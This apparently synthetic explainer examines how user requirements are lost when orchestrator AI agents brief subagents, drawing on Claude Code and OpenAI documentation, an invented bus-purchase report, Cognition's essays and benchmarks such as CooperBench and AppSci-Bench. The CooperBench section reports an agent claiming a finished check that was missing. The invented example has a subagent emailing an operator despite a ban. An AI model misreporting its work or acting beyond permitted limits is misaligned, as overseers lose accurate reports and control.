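# Requirements lost in handoffs from orchestrator agents to subagents

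## Orchestrators, subagents and the brief between them

Many AI systems handle a large request by dividing it among several programs that each run a language model. One of them, the orchestrator, splits the user's request into parts and writes instructions for each. The others, the subagents, carry out the parts and return their results, which the orchestrator merges into the answer the user reads. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about these tools, noted in March that coding agents widely support this arrangement.

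A subagent often works from the orchestrator's instructions and little else, so it can miss a requirement that the user gave the orchestrator. If a user asks for prices in euros and the orchestrator leaves that out of the instructions, the subagent will probably give prices in whatever currency its sources use.

### Agents and their context

A language model takes in text and produces more text, and an agent is a language model that can also act through tools, such as a web search or a command that edits a file. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026) used a team of agents to turn a theorem of quantum physics into a proof that a computer can check. They define an agent as a model with a fixed set of tools and a system prompt, a standing text that sets out the agent's role. Once started, such an agent runs on its own until it reports success,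 failure or a partial result.

The agent repeats a short cycle, which *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes as thought, action and observation. The model writes a reasoning step and calls a tool, and the surrounding software adds the tool's output to the text. The model then reads the longer text and starts the next cycle.

That growing text, called the agent's context, is all the input the model has when it produces its next output. It contains the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool outputs so far and any files the software has loaded. Only the context and what the model learned in training can affect its next step. If a requirement is missing from the context, the agent can meet it only by luck or because the requirement matches what the model would do anyway.

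When a long session nears the maximum context length, called the context window, the software commonly replaces older exchanges with a summary. Developers call this compaction. Zhu and colleagues warn that the summary can drop a constraint the user stated early on, and that the agent then continues with no sign of the loss. An orchestrator can therefore lose a requirement before it delegates anything.

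### One delegation call, step by step

Claude Code, a coding agent, is a convenient example because its maker, Anthropic, documents in detail what reaches a subagent. As of late November 2026, a subagent call works roughly as follows.

The orchestrator usually decides for itself whether to delegate, based on the request and short descriptions of the available subagents. To delegate, it calls a tool named Agent. The call consists mainly of the brief, which is free text telling the subagent what to do. A user can require a particular subagent by naming it with an @ sign, but the user's message still goes to the orchestrator, which writes the brief from it.

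Next, the software opens a new context and fills it with:

- a system prompt for that type of subagent, plus a few details such as the working directory
- the brief
- the CLAUDE.md files, in which users keep standing instructions for a project
- a snapshot of the state of the code repository, if there is one
- the full text of any "skills" (reusable packages of instructions) that the subagent's definition names

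A subagent's new context does not include the user's conversation with the orchestrator, the files the orchestrator has already read, or the memory notes it keeps across sessions. In its developer guide, Anthropic describes the brief as the only content a parent agent passes to an ordinary subagent, and tells developers to put file paths, error messages and decisions directly into it. Claude Code also does not give subagents the tool for asking the user questions, so a subagent that notices a gap in its brief may be able to message the orchestrator but cannot ask the user.

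A rule in a CLAUDE.md file reaches most subagents whatever the orchestrator writes, whereas a rule that the user typed into the conversation reaches them only through the brief. Two built-in subagents, Explore and Plan, skip the files to save time and money. Anthropic reasons that most rules need not reach these subagents because the orchestrator still has them when it reads the results, and it advises users to restate any rule that must. This reasoning is sound for something like formatting, which the orchestrator can fix afterwards, but not for rules about how to do the work. Anthropic's example of a rule to restate is an instruction to ignore a certain directory, which is too late to apply once the search is over.

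The subagent then runs its own cycle of reasoning and tool calls. When it stops, it sends back only its final message as a report, and the intermediate steps stay in its context. Claude Code scans the report for text that imitates system messages, marks the report as a subagent's words with no authority from the user, and passes it to the orchestrator. Anthropic warns that the orchestrator may summarise the report when it replies to the user.

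Work therefore passes between agents as written text in two handoffs, first in the brief and then in the report. Zhu and colleagues point out that nothing like a typed contract governs the brief, so a correct specification of the task depends on how well the orchestrator writes. If the brief omits a required currency, the subagent runs without the error that an ordinary function would raise for a missing argument.

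### What subagents inherit in current tools

Claude Code also offers forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of the orchestrator's whole conversation instead of an empty context. A fork has the same system prompt, tools and model as the orchestrator, and returns only its final result. The orchestrator can start a fork without a request from the user, and current versions enable this by default. Anthropic says a fork costs less than a fresh subagent when the task needs the same background, because the fork can reuse computation that the service has already stored for the orchestrator's conversation.

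OpenAI lets the orchestrating model decide how much context a subagent receives. In the Multi-agent feature of its API, still in beta in November 2026, the orchestrator starts a subagent by calling spawn_agent. The guide's sample call has three fields: a task name, a message (the brief) and fork_turns, which is set to "all". In fixed instructions added to every Multi-agent run, OpenAI tells the orchestrator that fork_turns controls how much context it passes on. The same orchestrator can therefore give one subagent the user's exact words and the next only a brief.

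Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, seems to work the same way. In a forum post, *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, a user found the same three fields in its call. The changelog of Trellis, a third-party tool that works with Codex, lists "all" as the default and instructs agents to choose "none" instead. Its developers had found that a subagent with the full history could read the records of the orchestrator's delegation calls, apply to itself a rule about waiting for subagents, and sit waiting.

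| | Claude Code, ordinary subagent | Claude Code, fork | OpenAI Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | None | All of it | As much as the orchestrator chooses |
| Tools | A reduced set | Same as the orchestrator | Same as the orchestrator |
| Model | Same by default | Same | Same |
| What comes back | Final report | Final result | Final answer, plus any messages along the way |

The two companies also differ in what an outsider can check. In the sample record in OpenAI's guide, the brief appears only in encrypted form. A developer reading such a record can see that a brief was sent and which subagent received it, but apparently can't tell what the brief omitted.

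Lu and colleagues built something in between. Their subagents have no access to the orchestrator's conversation, but the orchestrator can attach background notes to the brief, such as a style guide or a list of statements that earlier agents had disproved, with the counterexamples.

In some frameworks, a "handoff" transfers the whole conversation to another agent instead of giving a subagent a brief. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a documentation page for its Agents SDK, a triage agent passes a customer to a refund agent, which sees everything said so far unless the developer sets a filter. Oracle's agent framework also transfers the full message history. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with "agents as tools", in which a manager calls specialists for bounded jobs and keeps control of the reply. This second pattern has an orchestrator and subagents. Transferring the full conversation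 preserves the text of a customer's stated wish, while a brief can omit it.

### Why designers keep contexts apart

Designers have several reasons not to always copy the whole conversation to every subagent, even though a subagent that starts with a fresh context can miss requirements.

Parallel work is the simplest reason to have subagents. Anthropic notes that independent subtasks run in parallel finish in the time of the slowest one rather than the sum of all their times. For example, a code review can check style, security and test coverage at once. This speedup doesn't strictly require isolation, since forks can also run in parallel.

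The case for isolation is mostly about context length. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to the feature in Codex, describes "context pollution", in which logs and exploratory notes bury the useful information, and "context rot", in which a model's performance declines as less relevant text piles up. It recommends keeping the main agent on requirements, decisions and final outputs, and sending the noisy work to subagents. This is good advice, but it puts the requirements in one context and the work in another, with the brief to connect them.

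Some projects have to be split among agents. Lu and colleagues ended up with a library of about 227,000 lines of formal code in 705 files, and no model's context window could hold that together with the source papers and their written plan of the proof.

Separate contexts also allow specialised roles. A subagent can have its own system prompt, a cheaper model or a narrower set of tools. A reviewer, for example, can have tools for reading files but none for changing them. The physicists began with identical agents and added roles as bottlenecks appeared, until they had six. They used expensive models to write proofs and cheap ones for library searches, where a failed attempt costs little.

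A fresh context can also help with checking. In *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Soldani (2026) recommends using forks to continue a line of reasoning elsewhere but advises against using them to review it, because a fork inherits the reasoning it is supposed to examine.

Both companies limit their recommendation to certain kinds of task. OpenAI suggests a single agent when each step depends directly on the one before, and Anthropic prefers the main conversation when several phases share a lot of context. Subagents suit self-contained work, but a task can look self-contained even when some of its requirements depend on context outside it.

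### An invented example: electric buses in five cities

The following case is invented. A user asks an agent system for a report on electric bus purchases in Hamburg, Lyon, Kraków, Gothenburg and Zurich, and states seven requirements:

1. Use sources from 2025 or later.
2. Use official sources only.
3. Give prices in euros.
4. Mark estimates as estimates.
5. Use one definition of "bus" throughout.
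6. Keep the whole report to 2,000 words.
7. Do not contact the bus operators.

These seven and any standing instructions make up the full specification, which the orchestrator has in its context. The orchestrator starts five fresh subagents, one for each city, and sends each a one-line brief, such as "Research electric bus purchases in Kraków and report what you find."

The split is reasonable, since nobody needs the Lyon figures to look up the Gothenburg ones, but the briefs are poor. Soldani wants every brief to state the exact question, the sources the subagent may use, the actions it may take, the format of its report, the criteria for success, and when to stop and report uncertainty. The Kraków brief gives only a rough version of the question.

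The Kraków subagent might then find a 2023 article in a trade magazine, quote a price in złoty, count trolleybuses as electric buses and email the operator to confirm the number. It would have followed its brief to the letter. Better briefs would prevent much of this, but a requirement can disappear at other points as well:

- **Before the split.** Compaction shortens the orchestrator's conversation, and the ban on contacting operators drops out of the summary.
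- **In the split.** Dividing the work by city leaves no subagent responsible for settling what counts as a bus, or for sharing out the 2,000 words. Both are cross-cutting requirements: they concern the whole report or how its parts relate, and no single city's subagent can satisfy them.
- **In writing the brief.** The orchestrator has the rule about euros and puts it in no brief. If the finished report then fails on that rule, the failure is a handoff loss.
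- **In the wording.** The brief asks for "recent, reliable sources". Something of the first two requirements arrives, but a 2024 newspaper article would now pass.
- **In the subagent's work.** The subagent fills a gap in its brief with a guess, or ignores a requirement that the brief did contain.
- **In the report.** The subagent works out a price per bus by dividing a total budget by the size of the order, and returns the figure without calling it an estimate.
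- **In the merge.** One subagent did label its estimate, and the orchestrator cuts the label while shortening the text.
- **At completion.** The orchestrator delivers the report without checking it against the seven requirements.

Some of this damage is easier to repair than the rest. An orchestrator that still has the full specification can convert złoty into euros and cut an overlong draft, but it cannot unsend an email to an operator. The unlabelled estimate may be the hardest to catch, because the orchestrator received only the number, while the calculation showing that it was an estimate remained in the subagent's context.

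## Requirements that no single subtask owns

When an orchestrator splits a request, some requirements end up assigned to no subagent, even before it writes any brief. In the bus report, each of the five subagents covers one city, and none is assigned to compare the cities.

### Four kinds of requirement

How easily a requirement is preserved when a task is split depends on its form. A date limit is easy to preserve because the orchestrator can copy "use sources from 2025 or later" into every brief, and if all five subagents follow it, the report meets the requirement. The rules about official sources, marking estimates and not contacting operators work the same way. The danger is that the orchestrator will forget to include one of these rules, since omitting it from even one of the five briefs can leave the requirement unmet.

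The orchestrator can mostly handle the requirement for prices in euros by copying it to each subagent. But sources in Kraków, Gothenburg and Zurich will usually quote złoty, kronor and francs, so three subagents have to convert. If one uses the exchange rate on the day of the contract and another uses today's, the prices won't be properly comparable, even though they are all in euros.

The orchestrator has to divide the 2,000-word limit. If it copies the limit into all five briefs, every subagent can comply and the total can still reach 10,000 words. Equal shares of 400 words leave nothing for an introduction. Shares of 340 leave 300 words for one, but the subagent covering Hamburg may then have to cut material it needs while the one covering Zurich pads.

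The requirement "one definition of bus throughout" is about consistency between subtasks, so copying it into each brief achieves almost nothing. Each subagent will be consistent within its own part, but the Zurich subagent may count trolleybuses while the Lyon subagent leaves them out, and neither can tell that the rule has been broken. The orchestrator has to choose a definition and put it in each brief.

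Some requirements cannot be turned into a useful instruction for any single subagent and can be checked only in the merged work. None of the seven is purely of this kind, but a request to name the city that paid least per bus would be. A subagent that knows only one city could not answer it or check an answer.

The differences are easier to see in symbols. Let y₁ to yₙ stand for the parts that the subagents return.

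| Kind | Condition on the finished work | What the orchestrator can put in brief *i* | In the bus report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | r(y₁) and … and r(yₙ) | the rule r | Dates, official sources, euros, marked estimates, no contact |
| Divided | w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ) ≤ W | a share bᵢ, where the shares add up to at most W | 2,000 words |
| Relational | d(y₁) = … = d(yₙ) | a value d* that it has chosen | One definition of "bus" |
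| Whole only | g(y₁, …, yₙ) | nothing that guarantees g | None of the seven |

The orchestrator can turn a cross-cutting requirement into rules for its briefs by choosing shares or a definition. If every subagent follows those rules, the combined work meets the requirement. But the orchestrator has to choose before anyone has looked at the sources. It might exclude trolleybuses, for example, and the Zurich subagent might then find that the official figures don't separate them from other electric buses.

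### Cognition's case against parallel subagents

Walden Yan co-founded Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. His June 2025 essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents* argues that an agent's actions carry unstated decisions, and that subagents will make conflicting decisions if they can't see each other's.

The essay's example is a request to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. In Floyd's retelling, in *Your Multi-Agent System Is an Org Chart*, one subagent has to build the moving background with its pipes and hit boxes (the areas used to detect collisions), and another has to build a bird that the player can move up and down. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like a game asset and moves nothing like the one in Flappy Bird. A third agent then has to combine them.

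If both subagents instead receive the user's full request, they both produce something recognisable as Flappy Bird, but in two different visual styles, because the user said nothing about style. Their styles need to match, but there is no style to match until one of them starts drawing.

Yan's remedy is to share more context with subagents and to stop running them in parallel. Agentic AI's *Cognition / Devin*, a summary of the essay, recommends sharing full agent traces, not only individual messages. A trace includes the files an agent has read and the answers it has received, so a subagent can see the reasons behind the orchestrator's request. In a session recorded in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), Yan said that even subagents with the orchestrator's whole context clash in style, duplicate code and choose different programming interfaces if they run at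 the same time. Yan preferred to run them one after another, so that the second can read what the first decided.

For the bus report, the Hamburg subagent would settle on a definition and the Lyon subagent would adopt it. If the cities need equal effort, this takes about five times as long as parallel work, and an unsuitable definition from Hamburg would bind every later subagent. The accumulated text also grows until it overflows the context window. Cognition trained a separate model to compress it, which Yan described as a serious investment that not every team should make. Compression can lose requirements too, so the linear design moves some of the risk to the compression step.

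The Flappy Bird example is an illustration, not an experiment, and Yan's verdict rested on experience building coding agents with the models of the time. The essay accordingly dates its conclusion to 2025, when "running multiple agents in collaboration only results in fragile systems" (quoted by Floyd).

### The reply from research tasks

Anthropic published nearly the opposite advice within days. Its research feature uses a lead agent to send several subagents to search in parallel. On the company's internal evaluation, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent. One task was to list every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. According to the passage Willison quotes, the multi-agent system found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

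A subagent looking up one company's board doesn't need to know who sits on another's. Nearly all the rules for such a task can be copied to every subagent, and merging the results is close to concatenating them. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes the same pattern more generally, with each subagent independently searching a different facet of a question.

The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* acknowledges that work with many dependencies between agents is a poor fit for multi-agent systems, and that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does. LangChain's *How and when to build multi-agent systems* argues that systems whose agents mainly read are easier to build than those whose agents mainly write.

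Floyd asks whether finishing one piece of a task requires knowing what was decided in another. This is a better test than whether the subagents read or write, which is a good first filter but one the bus report would pass, since all five of its subagents only read. Floyd notes that two agents that only read can still conflict if the task is vague enough that each has to decide what it means, and in the bus report five subagents separately decide what counts as a bus. The 90.2% figure is little evidence about this risk, since independent look-ups such as the board-member task hardly test whether the parts agree.

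### What Cognition changed in 2026

Yan revised the position in April 2026. Cognition says on its blog that a "narrower class" of system now works, "where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". This means extra agents may advise, search and review, but only one agent at a time should make changes.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) describes three such arrangements. In the first, an agent reviews Devin's code and deliberately starts without Devin's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, and about 58% of them are severe. In the second, a cheaper model consults a stronger one when it gets stuck. The principle is harder to apply in the third, where a manager splits a large job among child agents and merges their results.

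Cognition had launched that manager a month earlier. *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes a coordinating Devin that assigns pieces of work to other Devins, each on its own virtual machine, and resolves any conflicts. The suggested tasks include testing an application page by page, auditing dependencies package by package, and converting old components to a new style in independent batches. Converting components this way certainly involves writing in parallel, so Floyd's summary of the revised position, many readers and one writer, is a bit too simple. Perhaps "single-threaded" is best understood as one writer for each piece, with pieces chosen so that they seldom depend on each other.

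One suggested task, replacing one icon library with another, also shows how to handle a shared decision. The coordinator writes a reusable instruction for each independent piece of the migration before starting the other agents. A common instruction can prevent two agents from choosing different replacements for the same icon, which would make the application look inconsistent even if the code still ran.

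Settling things beforehand fails when the relevant fact turns up during the work. According to ZenML, one of Cognition's open problems is how a child agent can report a discovery that should change what its siblings are doing. The Zurich trolleybus figures would be such a discovery. The coordinator can message a child mid-task, but it first has to learn of the discovery and recognise that it matters to the other children.

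### Splitting a task along its constraints

So far the advice amounts to cutting a task where its parts depend on each other least. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by treating a task as a constraint satisfaction problem. Such a problem has variables, allowed values for each variable, and constraints that each restrict some of the variables. A solution gives every variable an allowed value and breaks no constraint.

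Their example is a small scheduling job. Alice needs to meet Bob and Charlie separately. Alice and Charlie are each free in the morning at office *r* and in the afternoon at office *t*. Bob is free only in the afternoon at office *t*. The feasible slots for each meeting are therefore:

- Alice and Bob: {afternoon at *t*}
- Alice and Charlie: {morning at *r*, afternoon at *t*}

Alice's meetings with Bob and Charlie each need exactly one slot, and she can't attend both in the same slot. Bob can only meet in the afternoon, so the only solution is to schedule Charlie in the morning. Suppose an orchestrator gives each meeting to a different subagent. The subagent scheduling Charlie may well pick the afternoon, which fits all the information it was given but takes Bob's only slot. "Alice can't be in two meetings at once" is a relational requirement, so it isn't part of either subtask.

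To find good places to cut, Zhou and colleagues draw a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two variables that appear in the same constraint. They then compute a tree decomposition, which groups the variables into overlapping sets called bags and arranges the bags in a tree. Two conditions apply:

- Some bag contains all the variables of each constraint.
- The bags that contain any given variable form a connected part of the tree.

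Each bag becomes a subproblem. If the solutions to the bags agree on every variable that the bags share, they combine into a solution of the whole. The size of the largest bag measures how tangled the task is. The treewidth of a graph G is that size minus one, for the decomposition that keeps the largest bag smallest:

tw(G) = min over decompositions (max |Bᵢ|) − 1

Applied to the bus report, this separates two requirements that both looked cross-cutting. Let *d* be the definition of a bus and c₁ to c₅ the figures for the five cities. The definition constrains each city's figures, but the cities don't constrain each other, so the graph is a star with *d* at the centre. Five bags of two variables, {d, c₁} to {d, c₅}, cover the graph, and its treewidth is 1. Splitting by city is therefore sound, provided that all five subagents use the same value of *d*. Each brief has to state that value,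 because *d* is in every bag.

The word limit is worse because it constrains the lengths of all five sections and the introduction together. All six lengths must therefore be in one bag of the tree decomposition, so the treewidth is at least 5. Giving each part a fixed share of the words removes the problem by replacing the joint constraint with six separate ones. A running total also helps, since each agent then needs to know only how many words remain. In practice, this means the agents work in sequence, as Yan recommended for other reasons.

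Zhou and colleagues tested their method, ACONIC, on SAT-Bench, a set of logic puzzles told as stories, in which an agent assigns values step by step. The baseline gives the agent every condition of the puzzle, while ACONIC gives it only the conditions in the bag where something is currently wrong. ACONIC raised the share of puzzles solved from 49.3% to 58.1% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 21.5% to 36.5% with Llama-3-70B. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of reasoning and keeps the best, reached 34.8% with Llama, so much of that gain did not require the graph.

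A smaller comparison included ordinary divide-and-conquer, in which the model breaks the puzzle into independent questions:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 21.95% | 24,179 |
| Divide and conquer | 21.95% | 129,201 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 26.82% | 209,976 |
| ACONIC | 29.27% | 19,247 |

The percentages fit a sample of 41 puzzles, which would mean ACONIC solved one more puzzle than Tree of Thoughts. A more informative result is that divide-and-conquer used more than five times as many tokens as plain reasoning and solved no more puzzles, as one would expect if it separated parts of a puzzle that shared constraints.

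On Spider, a benchmark of questions that a model must translate into database queries, ACONIC scored 56.09% and Tree of Thoughts scored 50.68%. ACONIC's subtasks again ran in sequence, and each received part of the database's structure, the user's question in its original wording and the output of the previous subtask.

These experiments support splitting tasks carefully, but they don't test parallel subagents that have to agree. They also use unusually tidy problems. The constraints of a SAT-Bench puzzle are available as a formula, and Zhou and colleagues point out that a standard solver could solve it without a language model. They acknowledge that practical tasks often can't be described completely in logic because of ambiguity and fuzzy context. In the bus report, for example, someone has to notice that the definition of a bus is a variable before a computer can decompose the task.

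### Coding agents on parts that must fit

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tests parallel work by giving pairs of coding agents features to add to the same program. It has 652 tasks from 12 open-source projects. Each agent sees only its own feature's description and works in its own copy of the code, with up to 100 actions. The two can message each other at any time. The benchmark then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if every test passes.

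The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote a joint solution for every pool of features to prove that the features in it are compatible. They also chose features that would interfere with each other, and the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77.3% of tasks. The baseline is a single agent that implements both features.

With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as the single agent, which had both descriptions in one context and could adapt each feature to the other. Since the total work was the same, the gap is a fair estimate of how much splitting the work reduced success on these tasks. It isn't an estimate for delegation in general, because Khatua and colleagues selected features that overlap.

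Removing the messaging tool made no statistically significant difference to success rates, although agents that had it spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication. The version without messages is probably closer to ordinary subagents.

The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others, and pairs that avoided conflicts cited more line numbers and file paths. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents could agree on where to edit but often not on what to build. In one case, two agents successfully divided up the lines but never discussed the parameter values their code had to share, and the task failed even though their changes merged cleanly.

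A clean merge is therefore weak evidence that the parts fit. Lecture slides from UT Austin list, among common misunderstandings, the idea that separate worktrees (working copies of the same code) eliminate conflicts between agents. Separate copies stop agents from overwriting each other's files while they work, but the agents still don't share design decisions.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes. In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the job complete, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the remaining 26%, communication itself broke down, such as when a direct question got no answer. By this count, most failures happened after the necessary information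 had been sent, so better messages alone would not have prevented them.

An extra experiment on 46 tasks varied the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent adds another feature that has to pass, some decline would occur even without coordination problems. If features pass or fail independently, a 68.6% success rate for two implies about 83% for each, which predicts 57% for three and 47% for four. The measured rates are clearly lower, so coordination seems to get harder as agents are added, though 46 tasks from three sets is limited evidence.

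CooperBench has no orchestrator. Neither agent has the full specification, and nobody settles the shared design before work begins, so the results show what happens when a relational requirement has no owner. The benchmark doesn't test how much of the gap a good orchestrator could close by choosing the parameter values first and putting them in both briefs.

The tested models also date from 2025, and current ones may well coordinate better. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (late November 2026) enthusiastically describes Grimm, an internal tool at the hedge fund Situational Awareness that runs from two to more than a hundred Claude agents on one machine and lets them talk to each other. The post is a user's testimony, not a controlled comparison, and its author consults for the fund, which has a large stake in Anthropic.

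## Requirements left out of the brief

An orchestrator's briefs have to include any shared definition it has chosen and any rule that applies to every subagent. The orchestrator sometimes leaves these requirements out, even though they are in its own context.

### Anthropic's one-line brief

Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research feature gives an early example. At first, the developers let the orchestrator write short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then investigated the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

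The instruction fits a shortage in any year, and it doesn't give any subagent its own part of the subject. Anthropic found that with vague briefs like this, subagents misread the task or ran identical searches. They also left gaps and failed to find information they needed. The developers therefore taught the orchestrator to delegate in more detail, and concluded that every brief should tell the subagent:

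- the goal of its subtask
- the format of its answer
- which tools and sources it should turn to
- where its task begins and ends

Anthropic doesn't report results for short and detailed briefs on the same queries, or say how much the more detailed briefs helped. The developers started with about 20 test queries, which they thought were enough because an early prompt change might raise success from 30% to 80%. Those percentages illustrate the possible size of such effects and aren't results for the briefs. The developers also added rules on how many subagents to start, improved tool descriptions and changed the search strategy, so a better overall score would not show how much the briefs contributed.

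The four items describe a task well, but none of them is for listing everything the user required. In the bus report, the rules on dates and official sources belong under sources, and those on euros and estimates under output format. The definition of a bus could go under task boundaries. The ban on contacting operators has no obvious place, so an orchestrator could fill in all four items and still leave it out.

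### How a known requirement drops out

A language model writes a brief as new text, and it tends to reword the user's request unless something makes it copy the words. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Lost in Delegation* when they asked orchestrators for the release years of five books and had them delegate each book to a subagent with a search tool. Copying the title and the question would have been enough, but GPT-5 added a medium, such as "novel", to up to 98% of its briefs for older books. The result shows how seldom that model passed on the user's wording unchanged, although adding a detail is a different failure from omitting one.

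Paraphrase can remove a requirement without leaving a visible gap. If an orchestrator rewrites "give prices in euros" as "include purchase prices", the brief still covers prices but omits the currency. Paraphrase is especially risky for exact names, codes and numbers, because a file name that is only approximately right is useless.

Summarising can remove several requirements at once. An orchestrator that reduces the user's request to its topic will write something like the one-line Kraków brief, which leaves out all seven requirements.

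An orchestrator may also write as if the subagent shared its context. If the brief says "Use the agreed definition of a bus", a subagent that hasn't seen the conversation with the user can't tell which definition is meant. The orchestrator may not notice the problem even when it rereads the brief, because it still has that conversation in its context.

Readers usually can't tell from a finished brief why a requirement was left out. Researchers have mostly measured what is missing and have had to guess at the cause.

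### An audit of one lost field name

In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) traced one such detail through hundreds of runs. In their benchmark, a language model has to build a working AI agent, such as one that checks documents for policy violations, for a simulated business. In the researchers' own software, AppSciAgent, an orchestrator interviews a simulated business user, explores the company's data and delegates the coding to a subagent. The benchmark then scores the finished agent on new cases.

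The orchestrator calls the coding subagent with two free-text arguments, task and context. Every call starts a new conversation. Files from earlier calls stay in the workspace, but the subagent otherwise receives only what the orchestrator writes in those two arguments.

The orchestrator's system prompt states that documents will reach the finished agent as attachments with three fields: file_type, file_name and file_data. The document itself is in file_data, so code that looks for it under another field name won't find it. The document is encoded in base64, which represents any file as plain text.

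The orchestrator's guidance on delegation is sensible but general. Under it, the orchestrator should write clear, specific task descriptions, provide relevant context, and leave implementation details to the subagent. The guidance doesn't include an instruction to copy the interface word for word, and a field name is easy to mistake for an implementation detail.

In one build, an orchestrator running on Claude Opus 4.8 had to produce an agent for compliance review. In its brief to a subagent, it mentioned an optional list of files and wrote, "The document text is whatever is in the input". The subagent had to guess the field name, and its code tried content, data and b64 but never file_data, so the finished agent never saw the contract. The mistake didn't cause an error because the code used a lookup that returns nothing when a field is missing. The agent scored 0.37, compared with 0.50 in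 a sibling build where the orchestrator told the subagent to decode the file data.

Srivastava and colleagues then audited all 292 AppSciAgent builds that had produced code, from seven models and seven tasks. They checked two parts of the interface. On the three tasks with attachments, a build failed if its code never mentioned file_data. On the three tasks with a compulsory response format, it failed if the evaluation rejected at least half of the test cases for breaking that format. They assigned each failure to one of three causes:

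- **Handoff loss:** the orchestrator had the field name, but none of its calls to a subagent contained it.
- **Elicitation gap:** the orchestrator never obtained the field name.
- **Implementation error:** the subagent received the field name and still got the code wrong.

Handoff loss affected 29 of the 292 builds (9.9%). All 29 losses involved file_data, and 166 of the builds were for tasks without attachments, so the rate among the 126 builds for tasks with attachments, 23.0%, is more informative.

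Srivastava and colleagues attribute 19 of the 25 failures in the response format to elicitation gaps, six to implementation errors, and none to handoff losses. The orchestrator learns the response fields by asking the business user, whereas file_data is in its system prompt. Orchestrators may be better at passing on what they had to ask for, although the audit can't confirm this.

A wider problem in the benchmark was that orchestrators never learned some requirements from the business user, so they couldn't include them in the brief. Claude Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements the user could have supplied, more than any other model, while human participants obtained 83%.

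### Where the field name was lost

Of the 29 losses, 24 were in compliance review, four in slide generation and one in the analysis of customer calls. Each task had 42 builds. Srivastava and colleagues point to a difference in the task specifications. The specification for customer calls includes an instruction to decode file_data to read the transcript, while the one for compliance review has no section on the interface. A second mention of file_data, close to the task description, seems to have helped a lot.

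The rates also varied widely between models:

| Model | Builds with handoff loss, of 18 with attachments |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the loss as intermittent even in the weaker models, and argue that it would appear in every build if their software made it unavoidable. The loss was intermittent across all the tasks taken together, but on compliance review it was close to constant for some models. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had eight losses between them, so at least 16 of the 24 compliance losses came from the 18 compliance builds made by Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B.

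Compliance builds with a handoff loss scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. An agent that can't read the document will do worse, but the gap probably overstates the effect of the omission, because the models that lost the field most often also tend to build worse agents. The two Opus 4.8 builds described above differ by only 0.13, though a single pair is also weak evidence.

Opus 4.8 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex each read attachments in all 18 builds. In these setups, one agent reads the interface from a file and writes the code. Both models can evidently use the attachments field once they have its name, though the file may have helped as much as the absence of a handoff.

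### What a count of field names misses

The 29 losses are a lower bound on omissions in these builds. If the orchestrator passed on the field name only after the subagent had written the code, the audit counts the failure as an implementation error. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each had one attachment failure in which the name reached the subagent, and in either case it might have arrived too late. The audit also covers only failures, so it misses cases in which the orchestrator left out the name and the subagent guessed it correctly.

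Srivastava and colleagues measured field names because they are easy to measure. A program can search every brief and every piece of code for file_data. The orchestrator may also fail to pass on domain rules, the business user's answers or the conditions of a test, and no simple search would find those omissions. For example, the compliance task requires an agent that finds most violations without giving reviewers too many false alarms. If the brief contains only "find all violations", someone has to compare it with the original request to notice that the limit on false alarms is missing.

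Opus 5 and Kimi K3 had no losses in 18 builds each, which shows that general advice on delegation can be enough for a model to copy one exact name. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are largely immune to the interface failures their study can measure. But 18 builds is a small sample, and a model with a true loss rate of about 15% would still have no losses roughly one time in 20. Only six of each model's builds were for compliance review, where most of the study's losses occurred.

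The pattern also doesn't simply follow overall ability. Kimi K3 scored 31.3% on the benchmark's main measure, below Opus 4.8's 39.9%, yet Opus 4.8 lost the field. Srivastava and colleagues hypothesize that weaker models struggle to keep track of details over a long task, but they didn't test this.

They also suspect that Opus 5 omits other kinds of context from the handoff, because it scores lower in AppSciAgent than in Claude Code. The evidence is mixed. When the instructions told the builder to write its own tests and improve its agent against them, Opus 5 scored 44.7% in AppSciAgent and 59.1% in Claude Code. Without those instructions, it scored 55.7% in AppSciAgent and 51.7% in Claude Code.

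### Omissions across a whole set of briefs

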